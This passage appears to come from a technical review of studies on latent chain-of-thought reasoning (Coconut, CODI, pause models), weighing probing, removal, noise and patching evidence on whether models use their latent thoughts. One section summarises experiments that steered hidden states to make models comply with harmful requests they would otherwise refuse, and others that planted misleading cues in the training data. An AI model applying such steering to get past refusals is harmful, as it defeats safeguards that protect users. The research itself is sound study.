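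Aswal and colleagues averaged the attention from the last position before the answer over all layers and heads. On the graph task, GPT-2 Coconut and CODI put little attention on their thoughts, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' example. The pause model and mixed-curriculum Coconut attended to theirs, but the two controls without latent training also put substantial attention on thought positions, which they had never learned to use. The same happened on Llama. High attention therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to rely on its thoughts. It also doesn't show what information passes along the connection, or whether that information affects the answer.

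### Recovering whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe make the strongest case that the thoughts can be read. They confined this part of their study to arithmetic because the models hardly needed their thoughts on logic tasks. They looked for complete solutions instead of single numbers, using a backtracking search that starts from the final step of a reference solution and works backward through the top ten lens tokens at each position. In Carmen's puzzle problem, the last step is 30 + 40 = 70, so the search looks for 30 and 40 at positions before the answer. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. A solution counts as found only if every number appears in a possible order.

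For GPT-2 Coconut, the search found the original reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and allowing numbers to come straight from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models, Llama Coconut and the two versions of CODI, reached between 65% and 71% under the last rule, but only 8% to 17% if the starting numbers also had to appear in the thoughts. The headline range of 65% to 93% therefore mostly reflects intermediate results. The success rate also depends on solution length, falling for GPT-2 Coconut from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

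Ten tokens at each of several positions make a long list, so some solutions might appear in it by chance. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the lists for five solutions of the same length from other problems. Even the best of the five appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists are not broad enough to contain just any solution. But solutions to other problems mostly involve different numbers. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers, because a model might encode many easy combinations of them without following any particular solution.

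Reference solutions also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so the last step in finding the starting amount is 100 − 40 = 60. The lens showed 60, but it showed 140 more strongly, and the model answered 140. So the right solution can be readable without determining the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then developed a second method, forward chaining, which needs no reference solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and edits the question to test which calculation predicts how the number changes.

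In one of their examples, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the organizers have given out 10 times as many medals as the two have together. The lens shows 17 at the third hidden state of a Llama CODI model, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the 22 to 23 changed the decoded number to 18, which both calculations give. Changing the 5 to 6 changed it to 16, which only 22 − 5 gives. Changing the 10 to 20 left it at 17, which also rules out the second calculation.

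They tried this on 460 problems, with three edits for each step. For GPT-2 Coconut, they verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one edit per step had to succeed, 84% when two had to, and 67% when all three had to. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the wrong calculation in Ali's problem also passed one edit. They verified solutions much less often on problems the models got wrong, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for GPT-2 Coconut.

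These edits give stronger evidence than a static readout because they show that the decoded number depends on the question in the way the calculation requires, which a coincidental match would not. But editing the question changes everything the network computes from it. The model could calculate 17 in a thought and still reach 390, the answer to Ali's problem, by a separate route from the question, like the two-route model described earlier. To rule this out, researchers have to change the thought itself. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite patching experiments by Cywiński and colleagues as evidence that the intermediate values matter in a CODI model.

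### What a matched control can rule out

The pause model provides good evidence against one specific inference, from a readable pattern to a feedback loop that produces it. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{loop}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{no loop}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{loop})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{no loop})}\times\frac{P(\text{loop})}{P(\text{no loop})}.$$

If models without a loop show the pattern just as often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and observing the pattern doesn't change the odds. We already know that Coconut has a loop, but the same argument applies to the claim that the loop is what searches the graph.

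The pattern may still do some work, because the control may use it too. The pause model's thought positions can exchange information through attention, so it could store 30 at one position and use it at another without any feedback loop. On Llama, removing those positions lowers its arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, so they contribute something. Aswal and colleagues' controls support the conclusion in their main text that the patterns are not specific to latent reasoning. In an appendix heading, they call the patterns "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products with no effect of their own, which is a stronger claim that the controls can't establish.

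Finding a pattern in a model that doesn't use its thoughts would be better evidence that the pattern can appear without affecting the answer. GPT-2 Coconut comes close on the graph task, since its thoughts show the search pattern but it scores about the same without them. This isn't conclusive either, because a model that uses its thoughts but can also reach the answer without them would give the same result.

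More sophisticated ways of reading hidden states face the same difficulty. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which Aswal and colleagues describe as representing a hidden state by a sparse set of directions, each tied to a vocabulary entry. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these directions as a global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness for a shared store that many processes can access. Wu and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea to latent reasoning.

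But Bhatia, Blank and Nanda (2026) found cases in which the Jacobian lens suggested that a model was following a strategy, even though the directions involved didn't have the causal effects that the strategy would require. Researchers can still use this kind of readout to choose which part of a thought to change and to predict what should happen to the answer if their interpretation is right.

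## Does the answer change when the thoughts are removed?

Readable patterns in the thoughts can't show whether a model uses them, so researchers have removed the thoughts, corrupted them or swapped them between problems, and checked whether the answers change. On the graph task, Coconut and CODI do about as well without their thoughts, which is the main evidence that these models bypass them. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts usually lowers accuracy a lot, but the size of the drop varies widely between models, and part of it reflects how each model responds to having no thoughts.

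### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the model answer early, after zero to five latent thoughts. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave after all six thoughts, so even a change from one wrong answer to another counted. For each problem they recorded a first match, the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives its final answer, and a stable match, the number from which the answer no longer changes. For example, if a model answers 40 with no thoughts, 70 with one, 40 with two, and 70 with three or more, its first match is one and its stable match is three.

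They used the graph task, the arithmetic task and PrOntoQA, an older logic dataset with fewer distracting paths. On the two logic tasks, the latent models rarely needed any thoughts to reach a stable match, while models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, every model needed some of its reasoning, but the latent models needed a smaller share.

Cui and colleagues also varied the number of thoughts, but measured accuracy. They tested Coconut, CODI and two methods that supervise the thoughts more strictly, CoLaR (described earlier) and SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT, which they applied on top of CODI, trains the model so that a decoder can recover each written step from the corresponding thought.

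On the graph task, accuracy hardly changed for any method except CoLaR, even with no thoughts. On arithmetic, accuracy generally rose with the number of thoughts, but it was above zero without any. In that case, Llama CODI still solved about 30% of the problems. That is roughly what we would expect from answering directly, since a Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to do so solved 30.1%.

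CoLaR collapsed without its thoughts, to nearly zero on arithmetic and to about 50% on the graph task, which is what guessing would give.

### What the training contributes

A difference in training could explain why Coconut does so well on the graph task even if its latent thoughts do little there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that GPT-2 Coconut scores 98.0%, 22 points above a GPT-2 model that answers immediately (76.0%). Coconut also learned from written solutions, which the other model never saw.

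To separate the two explanations, they adapted a method from Cywiński and colleagues and trained models that can answer in three modes, using the same weights and training data: at once, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. On both logic tasks, Coconut did equally well with latent reasoning and with immediate answers, and CODI's scores in the two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage therefore seems to come from what the models learned in training, and the latent thoughts seem to add little or nothing when the model runs.

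This result is better evidence than a removal test alone, because a three-mode model has been trained to answer without latent thoughts. An ordinary latent model has had little or no such training, so a drop in its accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The result doesn't rule out that latent thoughts help during training, for example by moving the model gradually from written steps to direct answers.

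### Corrupted thoughts

Cui and colleagues also tried leaving the thoughts in place and corrupting them. When the latent stretch had ended, they added random noise to the latent embedding and then let the model write its answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension, which gives it a typical length of

$$100\sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}770 \text{ in GPT-2} \quad\text{and}\quad 100\sqrt{2048} \approx 4{,}530 \text{ in Llama.}$$

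The original vectors had average lengths of about 24 and 44. The noise was more than a hundred times as long, so almost none of the original content could have survived. For comparison, the same noise was added to the last reasoning token in models that reason in writing.

| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | Graph task, GPT-2 | Graph task, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 20.6% | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
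| CODI | 43.6% → 8.9% | 55.6% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 10.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 18.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 3.3% | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 43.6% → 0.1% | 61.7% → 0.0% | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

Written reasoning collapses under noise (last row), while latent reasoning often doesn't. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that latent models use shortcuts. However, the last row is a poor benchmark for how much a model should depend on its reasoning, because the noise probably stopped the written-reasoning models from producing a usable answer at all. They got almost none of the graph problems right, and a model guessing between the two options would get about half.

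The results on the graph task are more convincing. CODI on GPT-2 kept its full 80.8%, which it could hardly have done if the answer had to pass through the corrupted thought. The figure for Coconut on GPT-2 is less certain, because the main results give 89.0% under noise and an appendix gives 97.8% for what appears to be the same test.

### Does stricter supervision make the thoughts necessary?

Cui and colleagues conclude that stricter supervision makes a model less likely to bypass its thoughts. Their arithmetic results on Llama fit this conclusion well. Under noise, the weakly supervised Coconut and CODI kept 56% and 49% of their original accuracy, while the more strictly supervised SIM-CoT and CoLaR kept 18% and 13%.

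On GPT-2, the pattern disappears. Coconut kept 11%, CODI 20%, SIM-CoT 17% and CoLaR 15%, so the largest loss was in Coconut, a weakly supervised method. On the graph task, noise hurt SIM-CoT only slightly more than CODI, despite SIM-CoT's stricter supervision. Only CoLaR depends heavily on its thoughts on both tasks and with both base models, which could be due to something about CoLaR other than its supervision.

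CoLaR's dependence on its thoughts doesn't make it accurate. It solved 18.4% of the arithmetic problems on GPT-2 and 25.2% on Llama, compared with 16.8% and 30.1% for the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately. So a model can fail almost completely without its thoughts and still be only about as accurate as, or less accurate than, a model that never had any. Showing that a trained model needs its thoughts therefore doesn't show that they were a good way to solve the task.

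Cui and colleagues made Coconut depend on its thoughts on the graph task by changing its training in two ways. They kept examples from earlier stages in the later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step, so that it saw the final answer less often. With both changes, GPT-2 Coconut scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, it still scored about 94% or 95% under noise. So the training recipe can determine whether a model can answer without its thoughts. But 4.4% is again far below guessing, so the drop overstates how much of the reasoning took place in the thoughts.

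### Steering and swapping in larger models

These experiments all used models with at most about 1.2 billion parameters. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with seven to eight billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five Coconut thoughts. They then tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. They swapped the reasoning between questions, so that the model continued from reasoning it had produced for a different question.

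| Base model | Accuracy, written reasoning | Accuracy, Coconut | Answers changed, written reasoning | Answers changed, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

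Coconut's accuracy barely moved, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model does the reasoning while the thoughts act as placeholders. But the last column complicates this. On LLaMA 3, accuracy rose by 0.1 points even though almost 18% of the answers changed, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If the thoughts had no influence and the model always chose its most probable answer, none of the answers would have changed. (If the model sampled its answers at random, some would have changed without a swap.)

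The training also limits what this test can show. For these experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on PrOntoQA, where every problem is about which categories an entity belongs to, so the models never had to learn thoughts that would help with a question about law or medicine. Written reasoning transfers more easily because a pretrained model has already trained on a lot of it. The swap shows that these models don't depend much on their thoughts for MMLU, but they might depend on them more for the kind of task they learned to use them on.

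In a second set of experiments, they altered hidden states during the reasoning to try to get each model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a hidden state, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then made the smallest change to the hidden state that would bring the probe's estimate of harmfulness below a threshold. GPT-4o judged whether the model complied.

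On LLaMA 3, steering the written reasoning succeeded for 50% of requests, compared with 5% for steering the thoughts. On LLaMA 2, the rates were 58% and 0%. The gap was much smaller on Qwen (11.9% and 9.6%). On Falcon, the rates were 11.9% and 0%, but this model was hard to steer in general, and even altering every generated token worked just 9.4% of the time.

Trying to give the models a cheerful personality produced a similar contrast. On Qwen, steering the written reasoning raised the share of answers with the intended personality from 8% to 94%, while steering the latent thoughts raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%.

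These results are weaker evidence than the gap suggests. There are only five thoughts to alter, while a written chain usually has many more tokens. And the method changes a hidden state only if the probe gives the target concept a high enough probability. Zhang and colleagues found that the thoughts lie far from the embeddings of ordinary words, so a probe trained on ordinary instructions might not detect harmfulness in them. In that case the method would leave many thoughts unaltered, and we could infer little about their influence from a low success rate.

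Their last experiments planted misleading cues in the training data of LLaMA 3 Coconut. When option C was the correct answer to about 75% of the training questions, roughly 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test set were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they added passages related to the correct answer. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test passages pointed to the right answer, 13% without passages, and almost 0% when they pointed to a wrong one.

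Zhang and colleagues suspect that the latent thoughts encourage such shortcuts. They note that on HotpotQA the errors caused by misleading passages rose from 20% to nearly 100% after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), when latent thoughts replaced the first written steps. But the model had also seen the planted cues twice as often by then. Separating these explanations would require training a model with written reasoning on the same cues for just as long.

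### How binary is the case for bypassing?

Aswal and colleagues say that earlier work, such as that of Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, treats thoughts as either used or unused. This description partly fits Zhang and colleagues, who call the thoughts "pseudo-reasoning placeholders", which leaves little room for partial use. But they also write that the thoughts provide "at most a weak directional bias", which allows for a small influence, and they acknowledge that they haven't established a formal causal link between the thoughts and the quality of the reasoning.

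The description fits Cui and colleagues less well, because they report "varying degrees of shortcut behavior" and relate the degree to the strength of supervision. Dilgren and Wiegreffe count how many thoughts an answer requires, which isn't a yes-or-no measure either. The idea that reliance varies between models and tasks therefore predates Aswal and colleagues. They add the claim that individual thoughts can have a stronger or weaker effect, including in models that don't need them. Removal tests provide little evidence for that claim.

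### Removal in the matched controls

Aswal and colleagues ran their own removal test on Coconut, CODI and the two controls. On the graph task, removing the thoughts made almost no difference. GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy fell from 98.0% (95% confidence interval 96.6% to 99.0%) to 97.8% (96.4% to 99.0%), a loss of one problem out of 500. The pause model gained one problem, and CODI lost three and gained four.

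Mixed-curriculum Coconut was the exception. Without its thoughts, it missed 32 problems it had previously solved and solved 11 it had previously missed, so its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. If removal were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

On Llama, none of the 500 graph problems changed between right and wrong in any of the four models. Aswal and colleagues give the interval for this difference as 0.0 to 0.0, but only because their method resamples the observed results, which contain no changes. With 500 problems, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.6%.

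The arithmetic results vary much more. In the table below, a negative loss means that accuracy improved without the thoughts.

| Model | GPT-2, with → without thoughts | Loss in points (95% interval) | Llama, with → without thoughts | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 28.1 (25.6 to 30.5) | 33.2% → 12.1% | 21.2 (18.6 to 23.7) |
| CODI | 41.8% → 24.8% | 17.1 (14.4 to 19.9) | 44.6% → 23.5% | 21.1 (18.5 to 23.6) |
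| Pause model | 26.4% → 21.4% | 5.0 (3.5 to 6.7) | 26.8% → 3.9% | 22.8 (20.5 to 25.4) |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 30.8% → 39.1% | −8.3 (−10.7 to −6.0) | 51.7% → 49.4% | 2.4 (0.5 to 3.9) |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main results give 25.6% instead of 24.8% for GPT-2 CODI without thoughts.)

The intervals account for variation in which test problems were sampled, but not for variation between training runs of the same model.

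### From percentage points to problems

A model's loss in percentage points depends on how many problems it could solve before its thoughts were removed. The pause model on GPT-2, for example, can't lose more than 26.4 points. Aswal and colleagues also report how many problems each model solved only with its thoughts and how many it solved only without them, which allows a fairer comparison between models.

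Take GPT-2 Coconut. With its thoughts, it solved 35.7% of the 1,319 arithmetic problems, or 471. Removal turned 391 of these into errors and left 80 correct. It also turned 21 errors into correct answers, which gives 101 correct answers without thoughts, or 7.7%. The share of solved problems that the model lost is

$$\frac{391}{471} \approx 83\%.$$

The same calculation for the other models gives the following results.

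| Model | Solved with thoughts, GPT-2 | Lost on removal | Gained on removal | Share of solved problems lost, GPT-2 | Share of solved problems lost, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 471 | 391 | 21 | 83% | 70% |
| CODI | 552 | 297 | 72 | 54% | 54% |
| Pause model | 348 | 95 | 29 | 27% | 89% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 406 | 74 | 184 | 18% | 14% |

On GPT-2, the shares for the pause model, CODI and Coconut each have a sampling error of about three to five points either way. The differences between them are probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems, so reliance on the thoughts does vary between models.

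But the ranking changes between GPT-2 and Llama. The pause model loses a smaller share than Coconut or CODI on GPT-2, but the largest share of all on Llama. It has no feedback loop, so its losses on Llama may show only that it needs the extra positions to compute in.

The change in accuracy also understates how many answers are affected by removing the thoughts. On Llama, mixed-curriculum Coconut lost only 2.4 points, a net loss of 31 problems. But 95 correct answers became wrong and 64 wrong answers became correct, so removal affected 159 problems, about five times the net loss.

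These results don't show whether a model uses its thoughts by degrees within a single problem, because the test records each answer only as right or wrong. CODI's 54% could mean that it depends completely on its thoughts for some problems, like the patchy model described earlier, or partly on them for every problem, like the diluted model. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the probability of the right answer on each problem, with and without the thoughts.

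### What a model does without its thoughts

Removing the thoughts can also change how a model approaches a problem. This may explain the strangest result in the table, which is that GPT-2 mixed-curriculum Coconut does better on arithmetic without its thoughts.

This model keeps practicing written steps throughout its training, so with no thoughts at all it may write out the whole solution, much as the modified Coconut of Cui and colleagues writes out any steps that its thoughts don't cover. The accuracy results fit this explanation. Without thoughts, the model scores 39.1% on GPT-2 and 49.4% on Llama, not far below the 41.9% and 53.3% that Aswal and colleagues report for models trained to reason in writing. If so, the test replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning instead of removing the model's reasoning. One could check this by looking at what the model writes, but Aswal and colleagues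 don't discuss this possibility.

Ordinary Coconut always trains with six thoughts in its final stage, so zero thoughts is an unfamiliar input. Without thoughts, Coconut on GPT-2 solves 7.7% of the arithmetic problems, compared with the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report for a model trained to answer directly. On Llama the figures are 12.1% and 30.1%. Because the directly trained models do better without latent thoughts, part of Coconut's drop in accuracy must come from how it was trained rather than from a general need for latent steps.

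Removing the thoughts lowers Coconut's score by 28 points on GPT-2 and 21 on Llama. But in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison, Coconut with its thoughts scores only 16 points higher than the model that answers at once on GPT-2 (33.1% against 16.8%) and 6 points higher on Llama (35.7% against 30.1%). The first difference measures how much a particular trained model depends on its thoughts. The second is closer to what latent reasoning adds to the model's abilities, although it also includes the effect of training on written solutions.

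### Why surviving removal doesn't show that a thought was idle

Coconut may use its thoughts on the graph task whenever they are present, like the two-route model described earlier, so its results there don't show that the thoughts do nothing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model may perform some form of search when it has all its thoughts, even if it can answer without them.

GPT-2 CODI solved 24.8% of arithmetic problems with no thoughts in a test by Aswal and colleagues, but only 8.9% with a corrupted thought in a test by Cui and colleagues. If CODI could always answer from the question alone, corrupting its thoughts should have done no more harm than removing them. At least on arithmetic, CODI seems better able to answer from the question alone when its thoughts are absent than when they are present and wrong.

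The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups used different trained copies of CODI, and noise a hundred times longer than a thought could disrupt the network in ways an ordinary thought would not. On Llama, CODI's accuracy is also similar under the two interventions, about 30% with no thoughts and 27.5% with noise in the tests by Cui and colleagues.

To show that a thought has no effect on the answer, a researcher would have to replace it with other plausible values, instead of removing it, and find that the probabilities of all the possible answers stay the same. Measuring accuracy without the thought can't show this, because removing the thought changes the conditions under which the model solves the problem.

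## Which steps, and which parts of the network, carry the influence?

Researchers have changed one step or one part of the network at a time, because removing all the thoughts can't show which of them mattered. They agree that some steps affect the answer more than others, but disagree about which ones. In larger models, the answer seems to depend more on the question and less on the thoughts.

### Causal tracing

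Aswal and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues developed in 2022 to find where language models recall facts. They run the model on one problem (the clean run) and on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). The patched run repeats the corrupted run with hidden states copied from the clean run. They can copy the state at a single site (one layer and position) or at several positions together, such as all six thoughts.

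To compare the outputs, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. They average it over the tokens of the answer, skipping fixed phrases such as "The answer is:". The indirect effect of a site $s$ is then

$$\text{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{patched at } s)}{\overline{\text{KL}}(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{corrupted})}.$$

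A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative score means it moves the output further from the clean one.

For GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic, the average divergence is 10.157 in the corrupted run. Restoring all six thoughts reduces it to 3.165, and restoring the whole question reduces it to 4.877. The indirect effects are

$$1-\frac{3.165}{10.157}\approx 0.69 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{4.877}{10.157}\approx 0.52.$$

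These add up to 1.21, so they can't be shares of a fixed total. In an OR gate, each input would score 1 and the sum would be 2. Here is the same calculation for the other GPT-2 models, using the best layer for each site.

| Restored from the clean run | Coconut | Mixed-curriculum Coconut | CODI | Pause model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Thought 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
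| Thought 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Thought 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Thought 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Thought 6 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All six thoughts | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Whole question | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The first four thoughts matter most in both versions of Coconut. CODI's first five matter about equally, and the pause model's barely differ. Coconut's six individual scores add up to 1.8, far more than the 0.69 for all six together, so the thoughts must overlap substantially in what they can restore.

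Oddly, restoring the whole question recovers only about half of the clean output. If the model had recomputed its thoughts from the restored question, the output should have returned almost to normal, so the partner problem's thoughts were presumably still in place. If so, the last two rows show what happens when the question and the thoughts conflict. The thoughts influence the output more in both versions of Coconut, and the question does in CODI and the pause model.

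### What a score of 0.69 means

Coconut could score an indirect effect of 0.69 even if restoring its thoughts never made the clean answer the most probable one. The score measures the proportional fall in KL divergence, here from 10.157 to 3.165, rather than the share of answers restored. If the clean run is certain of a token, the divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the other run gives to that token. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 10.157 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.004%, and 3.165 to about 4%.

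It could also score 0.69 if the patch fully restored the output on 69% of the problems and did nothing on the rest. We can't distinguish this patchy case from the diluted one by the average alone.

Counts in the appendix suggest that the thoughts don't have the same 0.69 effect on every problem. The appendix appears to count a problem as recovered when the indirect effect exceeds 0.5. By that criterion, restoring GPT-2 Coconut's thoughts recovered 372 arithmetic problems that restoring the question did not, while the reverse happened on 136. These counts don't show how the effects are distributed on either side of the cutoff.

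### Small effects on the graph task

On the graph task, restoring the question recovers between 0.88 and 0.93 of the clean output in the four GPT-2 models. Restoring all the thoughts recovers about 0.07 in Coconut and 0.02 in mixed-curriculum Coconut. The 0.07 isn't specific to the thoughts, because restoring only the marker before them or only the marker after them recovers about as much in Coconut.

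The thoughts have slightly more influence on Llama. The last thought alone recovers 0.19 in Coconut and 0.17 in mixed-curriculum Coconut, but removing all the thoughts did not change whether any of the 500 graph results was correct. The thoughts therefore seem to have influence without being necessary. Again, the marker before the thoughts recovers more, about 0.3 in both models.

Aswal and colleagues also patched the outputs of the attention layers and of the MLPs (the feed-forward layers that process each position separately) instead of the whole hidden state. On the graph task, they found small effects at the thought positions, mostly through attention in GPT-2 and through both in Llama. They take this as further evidence that use is graded, but as argued earlier, almost any change to a continuous network has some effect. Choosing the best layer also favors positive scores. Comparing these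 effects with those of equally large but irrelevant patches would show whether they are larger than expected.

### Conflicting accounts of the Llama results

The text and the figure caption give conflicting descriptions of the Llama arithmetic results, and the tables support neither. According to the text, restoring the thoughts has a large effect in CODI but a negligible one in Coconut, mixed-curriculum Coconut and the pause model. The caption states that it gives the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

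| Restored from the clean run, Llama arithmetic | Coconut | Mixed-curriculum Coconut | CODI | Pause model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six thoughts | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Whole question | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Marker after the thoughts | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The tables are the better guide because they give measured values with confidence intervals. They show that the question has more effect than the thoughts in all four models, and that the thought positions matter most in the pause model, which has no feedback loop. The same GPT-2 caption lists CODI among the models that recover most from their thoughts, but in the tables it recovers more from the question (0.60) than from its thoughts (0.48). The disagreement may arise partly because the figures plot every layer and the tables give only the best one.

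The high scores in the last row aren't surprising. The marker after the thoughts is the last position before the model starts writing, so the later layers at that position may hold an answer computed elsewhere in the network.

With Coconut, restoring all the thoughts has a much smaller effect than it does in GPT-2 (0.20 against 0.69). The effect is also somewhat smaller with CODI (0.29 against 0.48). Aswal and colleagues suggest that Coconut's training may work less well on a model with more pretraining.

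### Zeroing one step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of removing a single thought, whereas causal tracing tests what a thought can restore. They set one of the six thoughts to zero, let the model compute the later thoughts from there, and recorded how often the final answer changed. They used Coconut and CODI with three base models: GPT-2, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B.

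On arithmetic, zeroing one thought changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers in several models, and more in some. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The rates varied from step to step and often peaked in the middle, whereas in the tracing results for GPT-2 Coconut, the first four thoughts had similar effects. The two methods can give different results because a thought can restore an answer that the model could also reach without it.

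Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and answers changed less often with stronger base models. Stronger models may still use their thoughts as much as weaker ones do, because, as in the earlier example with log-odds, a thought can have the same influence in two models but flip fewer answers in the more confident one. The answer format may also explain part of the difference between the tasks, because a small disturbance can change a number more easily than a choice among five options.

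A vector of zeros is unlike any normal thought, so Li and colleagues compared it with five other replacements, including the average thought at the same step and versions with random noise. In the two cases they show, both for CODI on Llama, the same steps stood out, although the weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The average thought is the most useful comparison because it keeps what is typical of a step and removes what is specific to the problem.

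### When the answer becomes available

Li and colleagues also stopped the model after each step and had it answer immediately. For each problem, they recorded the first step at which this answer was correct. On CommonsenseQA, the share of problems solved by a given step rose quickly and then leveled off. On arithmetic, it often kept rising until the sixth step.

This measure can overstate the value of extra steps. A problem stays on the solved list even if the model later switches to a wrong answer, so the share can only go up. A model guessing independently among five options at each of six steps would appear to solve

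$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$$

of the problems by the end. A model's successive answers are much more alike than that, but the curves still mix progress with repeated attempts. The results by Dilgren and Wiegreffe on stable matches avoid this problem, because they require the answer to stop changing.

### Skipping over steps

If latent reasoning worked like a written solution, each step would mainly affect the next one. To test this, Li and colleagues zeroed step $t$, read out the answer at a later step $s$, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens changed. The average KL divergence is the entry $W_{t,s}$ of an influence matrix, which has fifteen such entries for six steps.

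In models that reason in writing, adjacent steps accounted for at least 60% of the total influence between steps on arithmetic problems. The figure would be 33% if all fifteen pairs of steps had equal influence. In latent models, a larger share of the influence was between non-adjacent steps. Early steps in Coconut often had their strongest effect on the final step, while CODI's pattern varied more between base models.

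A transformer can easily skip steps because attention gives each position access to all the earlier ones. The results suggest that the latent models use this access, so information doesn't have to pass through every thought in sequence. But the comparison with written reasoning is uneven, because the researchers changed the entire thought for a latent step but only the hidden state at the last token for a written step, which leaves the step's other words intact.

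The study's graphs also simplify the matrices behind them. They show only the strongest outgoing connection from each step, and only if it reaches a tenth of the largest value in the matrix. A missing arrow therefore doesn't mean that one step has no influence on another.

### Early leanings and late commitment

A step can also matter because it settles a choice between answers. Li and colleagues looked for this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They sampled several runs per question and kept the questions that the model answered yes in some runs and no in others. At each step, they estimated the probabilities of the two answers and used the smaller one to measure how open the choice was. For example, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a score of 0.1.

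Li and colleagues estimated the support for each answer in two ways. When the model scored each answer in its usual format, one answer dominated from early on. A probe that read the thoughts instead found substantial support for both answers until a sharp drop at the last step. They conclude that the output favors an answer before the internal representation settles on it.

A simpler explanation for the probe result is that the probe may be bad at reading the earlier thoughts. A probe that can't find the answer will put both options near 50%, just as it would if the model were evenly undecided. The late drop could mean that the model commits at the last step, or that the answer only then takes a form the probe can detect. Changing an early thought to favor the less probable answer, and seeing whether the model then gives that answer, would help to separate these possibilities.

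### Are early thoughts hubs?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues argue that early thoughts are "causal hubs" with an outsized effect on the answer. They studied Coconut and CODI models with three to eight billion parameters. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of the answers, and keeping only the first one reduced this to 8.7%. Keeping the first thought therefore prevented about a fifth of the changes, close to the one-sixth expected if six thoughts mattered equally.

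Small edits to one early thought changed more than twice as many answers as removing all the thoughts. Rotating the thought toward a vector associated with an answer, without changing its length, flipped 21.5% of the answers. Moving it a single step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer flipped 24.1%.

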